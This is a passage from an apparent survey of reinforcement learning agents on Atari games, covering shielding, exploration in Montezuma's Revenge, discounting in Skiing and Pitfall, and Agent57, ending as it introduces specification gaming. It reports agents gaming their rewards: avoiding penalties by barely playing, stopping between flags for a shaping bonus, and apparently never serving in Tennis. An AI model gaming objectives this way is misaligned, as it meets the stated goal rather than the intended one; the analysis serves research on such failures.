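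A shield can also fail if its model of the game is wrong. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a version of Seaquest where oxygen drains by one unit per step. They then changed the game so that it drains twice as fast once it falls below a certain level. They measured how often each agent avoided running out:

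| Agent | Original drain | Faster drain |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 19% | 0% |
| Shield with a fixed model of the original drain | 100% | 0% |
| Shield that revises its model | 100% | 100% |
| Penalties for running out, no shield | 100% | 100% |

The unshielded agent used PPO, a common learning method, and trained for 10 million steps. It hadn't learned the rule reliably even at the original rate, so we can learn little from its failure at the faster rate. The revising shield detected that the oxygen was falling faster than its model allowed, corrected the model and recalculated which actions were safe. It also included a weak form of the missing half of the rule, since it blocked actions that would make it impossible to reach a diver's depth later.

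The last row of the table shows two agents that Georgescu and colleagues trained with methods that penalise rule-breaking. Both had perfect oxygen records before and after the change, but they scored only about 20 points, the value of a single shark. An agent can avoid suffocation by hardly playing, for example by never leaving the surface, so following the oxygen rule is evidence of skill only if the agent also plays the game.

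### What a score of almost one million proves

Later agents score far higher than any of these. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero averages just under one million points in Seaquest, and Badia and colleagues report the same for Agent57. This is practically the maximum, since the highest recorded score is 999,999.

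We can check whether such a score is possible without refilling. An agent that never refills gets one tank of oxygen per submarine. It also never delivers six divers, so its only points come from enemies, and these stay at 20 points each. If it destroys at most *k* enemies per tank, its total score *S* has to satisfy

$$S \le 20k \left(4 + \frac{S}{10{,}000}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the number of submarines: four at the start and one more for every 10,000 points. Counting only whole submarines gives these limits:

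| Enemies destroyed per tank | Highest possible score without refilling |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2,400 |
| 60 | 4,800 |
| 120 | 9,600 |
| 250 | 35,000 |

Suppose that an agent never refills its oxygen, that each tank lasts a minute, and that the agent destroys one enemy every second. It can't score more than 4,800 points, because it never earns an extra submarine. DQN could therefore have averaged its 1,705 points in 2013 without refilling once. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues examined scored about 5,000, which is too close to the limit to show whether it refilled. They knew that it did because they saw it refill.

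MuZero and Agent57, by contrast, must have refilled their tanks to score just below one million. Without refilling, an agent with that score would earn 99 extra submarines, for a total of 103, and would need about 9,700 points from each tank. It would have to destroy about 485 enemies per tank, which is eight a second if a tank lasts a minute, or four a second without a pause even if it lasts two. The agent makes only 15 decisions a second, and it has to aim.

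They must also have delivered divers. If each game stops after 30 minutes, as is usual, an agent that destroys four enemies a second, each worth the maximum of 90 points from the start, gets only 648,000 points. The rest of their score has to come from divers and oxygen bonuses, which the game awards only when the submarine surfaces with six divers. So these agents had learned to collect six divers and take them to the surface, which the earlier DQN never did.

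The score does not prove that they always followed the oxygen rule. With up to 103 submarines, an agent could lose one every 17 seconds on average in a half-hour game, sometimes because it ran out of oxygen or surfaced without a diver. An agent that scores so quickly is unlikely to lose submarines that often, but the score alone can't rule out occasional losses. Among the agents that Giacobbe and colleagues tested, higher scores were correlated with safer play (0.69), but all of the agents broke rules that a person would find easy.

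The score also doesn't show why the agent surfaces. Surfacing with six divers earns a large reward and also refills the tank. An agent that collects divers quickly and surfaces whenever it has six could keep its tank well filled while ignoring the oxygen bar. In ordinary play, it might look the same as an agent that monitors its oxygen.

With one diver on board and little oxygen left, an agent that follows the oxygen rule would surface, giving up the diver to refill its tank, while an agent that only counts divers would stay down to look for five more and suffocate. A strong agent may rarely reach this situation, so a researcher would have to create it by lowering the oxygen level or removing divers from the water.

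## How do agents handle keys and other things that must be collected first?

In Seaquest, the submarine must pick up a diver before surfacing for air. The best-known example of such a prerequisite is in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must find a key before a locked door will open. Early agents almost never reached the key. Later ones collect many keys and open many doors, mostly because researchers made the right sequence of moves easier to find. An agent can perform such a sequence without having learned that the key opens the door.

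### The first room, move by move

The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through a fortress. Each of its three levels has 24 rooms in the shape of a pyramid. Joe starts at the top of the first room, which has two locked doors and one key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves that take him to the key:

1. Climb down a ladder.
2. Jump onto a pole.
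3. Jump from the pole onto a raised platform.
4. Climb down a second ladder.
5. Walk left and jump over a moving skull.
6. Climb a third ladder and take the key.

On the way to the key, Joe dies if he walks off a platform or touches the skull. After getting the key, he has to go back up to one of the doors. The key is worth 100 points and the door 300, and nothing before the key earns any points.

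*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) explains that the door opens when Joe touches it while holding a key, and that this uses up the key. This makes the rest of the level harder. According to Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, a player must collect at least three of the level's four keys, save two of them until the third-to-last room, and visit at least 15 rooms. A player who opens the wrong door wastes a key, so it isn't enough to know that keys open doors.

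Picking up the key earns 100 points, which complicates any test of what an agent has learned. The agent can learn to fetch the key just for the points, as it would any other treasure, and then reach the door with it without having learned that the key opens the door. In Seaquest, by contrast, the submarine earns nothing when it picks up a diver.

### Why random play rarely gets out of the room

Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 correct decisions. Many different sequences of actions reach it, so random play finds the key far more often than it produces any particular sequence. With 18 actions to choose from, one particular sequence of 70 would come up about once in 10<sup>88</sup> tries. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) multiplies the chance of getting down the first ladder by the chance of getting past the rope, and so on,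 and estimates that random play earns about one reward every half a million steps. At 15 decisions a second, that is one key in about nine hours of play.

Getting out of the room is much less likely than reaching the key. Suppose a random player loses a life every 100 decisions and the way back is as hard as the way down. It would then reach the key in one life out of 5,000, and both the key and the door in one out of 25 million, or about once every five years of continuous play.

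However, an agent in the first room can get back to the top more quickly by getting killed after it takes the key. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (2017) points out that Joe keeps his keys when he dies and reappears where he entered the room. In the first room, that is his starting position at the top.

DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames. A purely random player would find the key about 100 times in that many frames, but DQN soon makes only a small share of its moves at random. The rest follow value estimates that contain no information about the key until the agent has reached it. Even if DQN found the key 100 times, its memory of a million experiences would hold only about two of those successes at a time.

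A3C, which trains several copies of an agent in parallel, did no better in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It scored 0 after more than 200 million frames, and its actions tended to get Joe killed almost at once. The researchers then rewarded their agent for reaching a series of hand-picked locations. It averaged 400 points, the value of the key and one door, and consistently left the room. This is good evidence that the main obstacle was finding the route, not carrying out the moves. We can't tell much from this result about whether the agent knew what the key was for, because the researchers had marked out the route.

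### Rewards for seeing something new

Researchers can also reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, without marking a route. The simplest version counts how often the agent has seen a screen, *N*, and pays a bonus that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. But exact screens seldom repeat, so most counts would stay at one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*, which comes from a model that estimates how probable each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before learning from it and ρ′ afterwards, then

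$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

The formula follows from treating ρ as *N* sightings out of *n* screens and ρ′ as *N* + 1 out of *n* + 1. If one more sighting raises the probability from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the pseudo-count is about 2, and the bonus is large. If the probability rises only to 1.005 percent, the pseudo-count is about 198. Seeing one screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so a new screen that resembles many old ones gets only a small bonus.

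After 50 million frames, a DQN with this bonus had seen 15 rooms, and one without it had seen two.

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures novelty by prediction error. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The second network's error is large on unfamiliar screens and small on screens it has often trained on, so the error serves as a novelty bonus for the agent. Agent57 also uses a novelty bonus.

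Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that the best earlier novelty-seeking agents averaged about 11,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge. One of them finished the first level in 10 percent of its runs.

Neither bonus contains any information about keys. Both make the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to a new screen, including taking a key and touching a door. The agent could still learn that doors require keys, because the game displays the keys Joe is holding and a door gives 300 points only when he has one. But to learn this, it also needs to touch doors without a key, so that it can compare the results.

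An experiment in *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* shows how much these agents relied on spare lives. With only one life, neither a double DQN nor an agent with intrinsic motivation (rewards such as novelty bonuses) got out of the first room. They may have depended on dying to get back to the top. Another possible reason, given in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020), is that the skull disappears after one collision, so an agent with a spare life can clear the path to the key.

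A third agent did escape with a single life and found five more rooms. It received a summary written by its designers, which gave Joe's rough location, the number of keys he held, and whether each key and door was still in place. This made the dependency between keys and doors much easier to learn, because the relevant facts were among a dozen values instead of thousands of pixels.

### Go-Explore's archive

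Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why novelty bonuses stall. First, the bonus runs out as places become familiar, so an agent that explores one half of a maze and then wanders into the other may have no incentive to return to where it left off in the first half. Second, the random moves that help an agent explore also make it fall off ledges on the way to a place it has already found.

The Go-Explore method stores the places it has reached in an archive. Each entry includes the moves that led there and a saved copy of the game. The program shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treats screens that look identical at that size as the same place. It then picks an entry, restores the saved game and makes up to 100 random decisions from there. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces the stored path to a place when it finds one with a higher score,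 or a shorter one with the same score.

After 1.2 billion frames, this search, which used no neural network, had finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs. It had collected three keys and saved two for the right doors only by keeping whatever worked, so finishing the level doesn't prove that a player knows the rule.

The search produces recordings, which are fixed lists of moves that fail once the game is unpredictable. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues trained networks to match the recordings' scores in games with random starts and sticky actions. Each network began near the end of a recording. Once it matched the recorded score from there, it started a little earlier, until it could play from the beginning. With ten recordings per network, all five attempts succeeded. The networks averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for a human expert, and finished the first level in 99.8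 percent of tests.

These networks responded to the screen, but they practised mainly around ten successful routes, and on those routes Joe always had a key by the time he needed one. A network could therefore do well by recognising where it was on the route.

In another version, the archive described each place by Joe's position, the room, the level, and the rooms where he had found the keys he was holding. The trained networks averaged 666,474 points, and the best run passed 1,441 levels. Recording the keys helps because standing at a door with a key counts as a different place from standing there without one, so the search explores from both. The researchers in effect told the program that keys matter, though not what they do. The follow-up paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), uses similar information and reports reaching the end of level 3, which it counts as solving the game.

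### Learning skills instead of single moves

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, needs fewer choices to reach the key because it learns *options*, skills that last for many moves. One network finds features of the screen that change slowly during play and that the agent's actions can influence. For each feature, a second network learns one skill that raises it and one that lowers it. Slow features tend to have different values in regions that are hard to travel between, so these skills move Joe from one region to another. A main network chooses among the 18 ordinary actions and ten skills, and it can reach the key with a handful of skills instead of about 70 single moves.

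Some of the skills also worked in rooms the agent had never seen. The researchers took a copy of Wayfarer from very early in training, when it had experienced only the first room, and placed it in other rooms. One skill still moved Joe right and down ladders, and another moved him left along ropes. Both avoided skulls. Lintunen and Machado selected these two examples and describe such evidence as anecdotal. The agent learned ways of moving that do not depend on one route, but these skills do not concern keys or doors.

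In training runs of 200 million frames with sticky actions, Wayfarer outperformed Rainbow and two other strong agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It did not beat the human reference in either game.

### Private Eye and Frostbite

In Private Eye, the player is a detective who has to find items and carry each to the right place. The agent has to learn both that an item is worth having and where it belongs. The distances are also much longer than in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching the gun, an important item in the case, takes about 600 correct decisions. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward 70 decisions away to about half its value, and one 600 decisions away to 0.24 percent.

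One of Wayfarer's skills led the detective to the gun after 6 percent of the training. The skill's reward came only from changes in a slow feature of the screen, so it could learn the route there without any information about what the gun was for.

Other recent agents still fail much earlier when they have little practice. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared agents against new policies trained entirely inside those agents' world models. The benchmark allows 100,000 steps per game. When an agent and a new policy tied in Private Eye, both had collected only the small reward in the first scene.

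Frostbite is easier to learn from points. The player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, and each jump onto a fresh floe earns points and adds a block. Only when the igloo is complete can the player go inside and finish the level. An agent therefore earns points for building long before it discovers that a complete igloo lets it finish the level. To test whether an agent has learned this prerequisite, a researcher could start the game with the igloo either complete or missing one block, and see whether the agent heads for the door only when the igloo is complete.

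### How to tell a rule from a route

Similar changes to the first room of Montezuma's Revenge would separate an agent that knows what the key does from one that repeats a route:

| Change | Agent that knows the rule | Agent that repeats a route |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in a different place | Fetches it there, then goes to a door | Goes to the old place |
| Joe starts with the key, and no other key is in the room | Goes straight to a door | Goes down to where the key used to be |
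| The doors are already gone | Can leave without the key | Fetches the key first |

The second change is the most informative. Moving the key mainly tests whether the agent recognises it. Removing the doors gives an unclear result, because an agent that has learned the rule might still fetch the key for its 100 points. A failure in any of these tests is hard to interpret unless the agent can navigate the altered room.

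Something like the second test happens in ordinary play when Joe dies after taking the key and reappears at the start still holding it. If the agent went down the ladder when Joe had no key but now goes to a door, its choice probably depends on the key. However, the agent may have practised this exact situation many times, so giving Joe a key in a room where it has never carried one would be a more convincing test.

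The nearest published test among recent work comes from Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*. They rebuilt the room with three platforms, extra skulls and a different route to the key, and gave their agent no demonstration of the new layout. The agent had seen less than 1,000 frames of play in the original room, in which the demonstrator never scored a point. From these frames, a language model wrote many short programs, each predicting one thing, such as how Joe moves when he touches a ladder. PoE-World combines their predictions by multiplication:

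$$p(\text{next}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next})^{\theta_i}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction of program *i*, and θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight that grows if the program helps predict what happened. A separate planner uses the combined model to search for a path.

The planner reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts in the original room and 4 of 9 in the rebuilt one. PPO never reached it in either room, even after 20 million steps. An agent that repeated a route would have failed in the rebuilt room, so the planner's result is good evidence that PoE-World had learned rules of movement that apply to a new layout. But the researchers had told the planner to reach the key, and the test ended there, so it did not show whether the agent had learned that the key opens a door.

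### Agents that write the dependency down

Some agents represent the dependency explicitly, so a researcher can read it instead of inferring it from behaviour. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* learned rules for the first room from successful demonstrations, in a version of the task that ends when Joe loses a life. Under one rule, the door becomes a "door with key" when Joe reaches the key. Under another, reaching a door with key leads to success. But the demonstrations all followed nearly the same path, so they offered little evidence against other rules that would fit that path equally well.

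AgentOWL, which Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) describe in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, learns a series of goals of the form "touch this object". When it cannot reach a goal, a language model suggests an earlier goal that might have to come first. AgentOWL then tries the two in order and tracks how often this works, so it can discover that a suggested prerequisite is useless. The researchers chose the rooms themselves and arranged the goals from easy to hard, which removed part of the problem.

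In another test, AgentOWL started Private Eye from a new point and had to reach three goals it had already mastered. It reached them in 2, 1 and 26 percent of attempts. After it learned one more skill, returning to the original starting point, it reached all three every time without further training. The agent could combine skills in a new order, but it did so by going back and following the routes it knew. The low scores without the extra skill suggest that the old skills depended heavily on where the agent started.

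PoE-World and AgentOWL both use *OCAtari* (2023), software that turns the game into a list of labelled objects. The label "key" gives a language model a lot of information, because its training text includes a great deal about keys and doors and possibly about this game. An agent that uses a language model may therefore act as though keys open doors without having learned this by playing.

The same problem affects *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which did include the door in its test. It divided the first room into eight steps, including taking the key (the fifth), unlocking the door (the seventh) and leaving (the eighth). A language model chose the moves using predictions about where each action would take Joe. If Joe died or got stuck, the program went back to the last completed step.

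Dong and colleagues tested five language models, each with three sources of predictions. Nine of the 15 combinations stopped after taking the key, three stopped earlier and three completed the room. A model that stopped at the key may still have known about the door. Claude 4 Sonnet stopped there with all three sources but completed the room when it could look ahead in the real game, so at least part of its difficulty was probably getting Joe back safely.

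All three successes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one of them, the predictions of Joe's position were almost never exactly right, so accurate predictions cannot explain why the model finished. The model may have relied on prior knowledge of keys and on the chance to retry each step.

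## Why does one algorithm fail in different ways in different games?

DQN plays every game with the same network design and almost the same settings, so the differences between its failures come mostly from the games. It fails at Montezuma's Revenge because random play rarely finds the first points, but in other games it finds points easily and still plays badly. Badia and colleagues name four games that had consistently defeated deep reinforcement learning agents before 2020: Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where the first reward is hard to find, and Skiing and Solaris, where the reward comes long after the actions that earned it.

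A low score doesn't show which problem an agent has, and a change that helps in one game can do harm in another.

### Late reward in Skiing

In Skiing, the player races downhill through a series of gates. The score is the negative of the time in hundredths of a second. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the time, which lowers the score by 500, but the game applies these penalties only at the end of the run. A perfect run scores −3,272, so it lasts just under 33 seconds, in which the agent makes about 490 decisions.

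With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 490 decisions away shrinks to 0.99^490, or about 0.7 percent, of its full size. When the agent misses the first gate, the 500 points it will lose at the finish therefore count as only 3.6. It loses more than that (6.7 points) to the clock between one decision and the next, so it has almost no reason to steer towards the gate. With a discount factor of 0.998, the penalty would keep 37 percent of its size, and with 0.9999 it would keep 95 percent.

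Discounting also rewards dawdling. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022), a thesis that uses Skiing as a test, explains that an agent with a low discount factor prefers to finish later because this postpones the penalty. Suppose that the agent will lose *D* points at the finish. Waiting for one more decision costs 6.7 points of time but shrinks the discounted penalty by a fraction 1 − γ, so waiting pays whenever

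$$D > \frac{6.7}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.99, the limit is 670 points, and an agent that has missed two gates gains by standing still. With γ at 0.998, it would have to miss seven gates before standing still helped. With γ at 0.9999, the limit is 67,000 points, far more than an agent can lose by missing gates.

MuZero's score in Skiing fits this explanation: it got −29,968, compared with −17,098 for random play. *HackAtari* (2024), which describes software for modifying Atari games, gives the number of gates as 32, so missed gates can account for at most 16,000 of the points MuZero lost. The other 14,000 or so were for time, so it spent at least about 140 seconds on the slope. The score doesn't show whether it stood still or kept running into things.

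Reward clipping adds to the problem because the agent receives the same penalty for missing ten gates as for missing one. According to the thesis, clipping is enough to stop Rainbow from learning the game.

Researchers have repaired this failure in several ways:

- *A higher discount factor.* In tests by Badia and colleagues, a version of R2D2 with a discount factor of 0.997 averaged −10,784. With 0.9999 it averaged −4,596, close to the human reference of −4,337.
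- *A more stable learning rule.* DQN's estimates can grow without limit when the discount factor is close to 1, because the network learns from targets that contain its own estimates. Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, measured each error twice, once against the older copy of the network and once against the current one, and trained on the larger of the two. This stops the error from jumping when the current network replaces the older copy. They also removed reward clipping, and reported the best Skiing score up to that time. The thesis concedes that a comparison with Agent57 is unfair, because the discount factor had been tuned to the game.
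- *Credit that skips the delay.* Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, trained a network to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier situations. The agent then received each situation's predicted contribution as an immediate reward. It reached the human reference in under 1.5 billion steps, against 43.5 billion for Agent57's best run, although results varied a lot between training runs.
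- *A different reward.* *HackAtari* proposes paying 100 points for each gate as the player passes it.

The last method can create a new problem. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the researchers added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags, to encourage the agent to go between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags. The researchers then added a reward for speed.

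### Penalties before any reward in Pitfall and Tennis

In Pitfall, the player runs through a jungle in search of treasure. Hazards such as rolling logs take points away, and the player may take hundreds of actions before reaching the first treasure. Random play scores −229, so an agent just beginning to learn loses points by moving, while one that stands still scores 0.

MuZero and several versions of R2D2 scored exactly 0.00. They evidently found no treasure and lost no points to hazards, and may have stood still or moved around somewhere safe. One of these versions had a discount factor of 0.9999, so looking further ahead was not enough to find treasure.

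Even an agent that knew about the treasure could have reason to stay put. Suppose the treasure is 20 seconds away and the agent will hit one log after two seconds. With reward clipping, the treasure is worth +1 and the log −1. A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks these to 0.05 and −0.74, so the trip counts as a loss even though the treasure is worth thousands of points in the game's score.

A novelty bonus fixed the failure in Pitfall. Badia and colleagues report that Never Give Up, which uses such a bonus, was the first agent to score above zero in the game without game-specific knowledge. Agent57, which builds on Never Give Up, averages 18,756, compared with a human reference score of 6,464.

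In Tennis, too, an agent can avoid losing by doing nothing. A random player loses almost every point and scores −23.8, where −24 is the worst possible result. MuZero scored exactly 0.00, probably by avoiding serving, because nobody can lose a point until play starts. This is an inference from the score, but finished matches would be very unlikely to average exactly zero.

A version of R2D2 without a novelty bonus scored 24.00 in Tennis, the maximum, but 0.00 in Pitfall. This is probably because an agent in Tennis has a chance to win a point within seconds of serving, while an agent in Pitfall may meet many hazards before it finds any treasure.

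### Clipped reward in Pac-Man

In the Pac-Man game that Zahavy and colleagues studied, an ordinary dot is worth 1 point, the large dot in each corner is worth 5, and a bonus box that appears occasionally is worth 100. DQN clips all three rewards to +1. It plays the game very well, but they found that it estimated a lower value for situations with a visible bonus box than for those without one. They attributed this to clipping.

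Clipping explains why the box doesn't raise the estimate much, but not why the estimate is lower. The agent's estimates also varied with the number of dots left. If the box tends to appear when few dots remain, the estimate could be low because there is little left to collect.

Clipping removes only information about the size of a reward. The same agent went after the four large dots in a fixed order, even though clipping made each worth no more than an ordinary dot. Eating a large dot also makes the ghosts harmless for a while, which helps the agent survive to collect more rewards.

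Agent57 handles large rewards by learning its value estimates on a compressed scale:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right) + 0.001x$$

On this scale, 1 point becomes 0.42, 5 points become 1.45 and 100 points become 9.15. The box is therefore worth 22 times as much as a dot rather than 100 times, which is still enough to make a detour worthwhile. Agent57 averages 63,994 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with a human reference score of 6,952. We can't tell from this score how much the scale contributed, because Agent57 differs from DQN in many other ways.

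### The second screen in Breakout

A player who clears the wall of bricks in Breakout gets a second, identical wall. Zahavy and colleagues put the highest possible score at 896, or 448 points for each wall, and noted that the leading agents of the time scored around 450. Those agents had apparently learned to clear the first wall but scored almost no points on the second.

In Breakout, the DQN cut a tunnel through the left side of the wall and sent the ball through it, so that the ball bounced along the top and broke many bricks at little risk. It had trouble once only a few bricks remained, because the ball often settled into a fixed path that missed them all and the agent kept returning it the same way.

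Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the score display caused the trouble with the second wall. The two walls look alike, but the digits at the top of the screen are different. They made saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive, and the digits stood out. A network that links high value to the digits of a half-finished first wall could make errors when new digits appear. They suggested training an agent with the score hidden but did not do so.

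Later agents solved the problem without hiding the score. Agent57 averages 790 points in Breakout, and its published settings don't mention doing so. MuZero averages exactly 864, twice the 432 points for one wall, which suggests that the maximum in this version of the game is 864, not 896. The score digits therefore don't prevent an agent from learning to clear the second wall. They may still have misled DQN, which could have had too little practice on the second wall to learn that the digits don't matter.

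### What four frames leave out of Private Eye

DQN has no memory beyond its four stacked frames. This can be a serious handicap in Private Eye, where the detective has to search many scenes.

Suppose the detective is at a crossroads and an item lies to the left. In one playthrough he hasn't been there yet, and in another he has already searched it. DQN's four input frames are identical in both. If going left is worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, and both are equally common, DQN's estimate for going left settles at about 5 in each. More training doesn't help, because the frames don't show whether he has already searched there.

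Wang and Ueda therefore describe Private Eye and Venture as not fully learnable. But their agent, a form of DQN, scored higher in both games when they raised the discount factor, so missing information was only part of the problem.

The usual remedy is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one decision to the next. R2D2 has one, and so does Agent57, which receives a single frame at a time. Badia and colleagues report these average scores in Private Eye:

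| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| MuZero | 15,300 |
| R2D2 with a fixed discount factor | 21,730 |
| R2D2 with a choice of discount factors | 40,700 |
| Never Give Up with separate networks for points and novelty | 63,953 |
| Human reference | 69,571 |
| Agent57 | 79,716 |

Memory alone did not bring R2D2 close to the human reference. The two agents with a novelty bonus did much better, which suggests that finding the items was a large part of the difficulty. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of memory, because all the agents in the table except MuZero have the same kind of memory.

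### How Agent57 adapts to each game

The repairs for these games conflict. Skiing requires a very high discount factor, but R2D2 became unstable when Badia and colleagues used 0.9999 in every game. A novelty bonus helps in Pitfall and is a distraction elsewhere. Agent57 avoids a single compromise by learning 32 policies at once. Each has its own discount factor γ, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own exploration strength β, between 0 and 0.3. It learns from the reward

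$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

The most exploratory policies have the lowest discount factors, because novelty bonuses arrive all the time while points may be rare.

The novelty bonus combines two measures. The first compares the current screen with earlier ones from the same game, using only features that the agent's actions can influence. Otherwise, an agent could collect bonuses by standing still while the scenery moves. The second, random network distillation, multiplies the bonus by up to five if the screen is rare across all of training.

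A controller decides which policy plays. It treats the 32 policies like slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit:

1. Before each game, it picks a policy. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it takes the policy with the highest value of $\hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{1/N_j}$, where $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the policy's average score over the last 160 games and $N_j$ is how often it played in them. The second term favours policies that have had few chances.
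2. The agent plays the whole game with that policy.
3. The controller records the undiscounted score, and the experience goes into a shared memory from which all 32 policies learn.

In Skiing, the controller soon settled on a high discount factor. In Hero, it selected strong exploration and a low discount factor throughout. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it began with exploratory policies and later moved to policies that give more weight to distant rewards.

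Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate future points and future novelty. Never Give Up used one network for both and played no better than at random in Surround, a game in which each player tries to trap the other. The novelty-seeking that had helped in Pitfall caused this failure, because trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the familiar starting position, while wandering keeps producing new screens. With separate networks, Never Give Up's score in Surround rose to 9.8 out of a possible 10.

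### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

The two R2D2 versions in Skiing differ mainly in the discount factor, so their scores strongly suggest that the agent's time horizon was the obstacle. The scores don't show whether the penalty was too small after discounting to affect learning or the agent had learned to postpone it, because a higher discount factor fixes both problems.

Solaris shows why a diagnosis should not be carried over from one game to another. Its rewards come late, as they do in Skiing, and Badia and colleagues put the two games in the same category, but that doesn't identify which part of the agent needs to change. Raising R2D2's discount factor to 0.9999 seems to have hurt in Solaris. That version averaged 14,815 points, compared with 52,501 for one with the lower discount factor. Training the recurrent network on sequences of 160 decisions instead of 80 increased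 Agent57's average from 17,254 to 44,200.

In Pitfall, the novelty bonus rewards the agent for moving, which offsets the penalties, and guides the search towards places the agent hasn't seen. The bonus could therefore have worked whether the agent had failed earlier because penalties discouraged it from moving or because it had never found any treasure.

A more convincing test adds the suspected cause to a game the agent already plays well. Raposo and colleagues did this with Catch, a simple game of catching falling balls with a paddle. Their basic agent, IMPALA, easily learned the normal version. When they withheld all rewards until the end of 20 attempts, it caught an average of only 13 of the 20 balls, even after 200 million steps. Nothing else had changed, so the delay caused the failure. The agent with synthetic returns learned to catch all 20.

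Raposo and colleagues also tested a delay filled with unrelated rewards. The agent could pick up a key, then spent 60 steps collecting apples for points, and then came to a door that opened only with the key. IMPALA learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key reliably. Raposo and colleagues note that a high discount factor does not generally help here, because it also gives more weight to the apples, which have nothing to do with the key.

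*Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) applies the same kind of delay to Atari versions of Tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man by giving the whole score at the end of the game. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 then faces a very different problem, because a point that was two seconds away can now be several minutes away. The paper's claim that the delay doesn't change the optimisation problem is true of the undiscounted score.

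### Which games remain hard with little practice?

How hard a game is depends partly on how long the agent trains. After a billion frames, Agent57 scored 34 in Bowling, barely above the random-play score of 23. After 90 billion, it scored 240, well above the human reference of 161. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME, a later agent based on Agent57, reached 262 after only 200 million frames. Bowling was evidently hard for Agent57's way of learning, not for learning agents in general.

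Recent work often uses a much smaller budget of 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play. Private Eye remains hard at this budget, and some of the agents that Lu and colleagues tested never scored in Freeway. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. Random steps up and down tend to cancel out, so an untrained agent rarely gets across. Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the agents that never scored might have got across in other runs. With long training the game becomes easy, and R2D2 with a choice of discount factors scores 34 against a human reference of 29.6.

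Skiing also remains a problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) calls the game's standard reward malformed and sparse. The researchers trained their agents with a substitute reward based on orientation, speed and passing gates, then tested them on the original score. Such a test can show that an agent skis well, but not that it could have learned to do so from the game's own reward.

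### Tests that would separate the explanations

For most of these failures, a fairly small change to the game or the training would distinguish between the remaining explanations. Where only scores have been published, the behaviour in the table is an inference.

| Game | Visible behaviour | Competing explanations | Test that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | Very slow runs, missed gates | The penalty is too distant to matter, or the agent gains by postponing it | Keep the penalty at the end but make every run last equally long, so that waiting gains nothing |
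| Pitfall | Score of exactly 0, probably little movement | Penalties discourage movement, or random search never reaches treasure | Remove the penalties during training and see whether the agent finds treasure |
| Tennis | Score of exactly 0, probably no serve | The agent can play but avoids the risk, or it cannot return the ball | Have the game serve automatically and watch the rallies |
| Pac-Man | Low value estimates when the bonus box is visible | Clipping hides the bonus, or few dots remain when the box appears | Add the box to screens that are otherwise unchanged, for agents trained with and without clipping |
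| Breakout | Play stalls with few bricks left, scores near 450 | The score digits mislead the agent, or it has had too little practice on the second wall | Show the second wall with the digits that normally accompany the first |
| Private Eye | Little progress after the first reward | The agent lacks memory, or it never finds the items | Train agents with and without memory, keeping the discount factor and novelty bonus the same |
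| Freeway | No crossing within 100,000 steps | The agent never finds the first reward, or it cannot learn from it | Start some training games with the chicken one step from the other side |

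## When does a high score come from play the designer did not intend?

The failures in Skiing and Pitfall show up as low scores. An agent can also score highly while playing in a way that the game's designer would hardly call success. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that title for behaviour that meets an objective as written but not as intended. In Atari games it has three main sources:

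- *Legal play that ignores the apparent goal.* The game works as programmed, but an agent can collect points without doing what the manual describes.
- *Program errors.* A bug in the game pays out points that its rules don't provide for.
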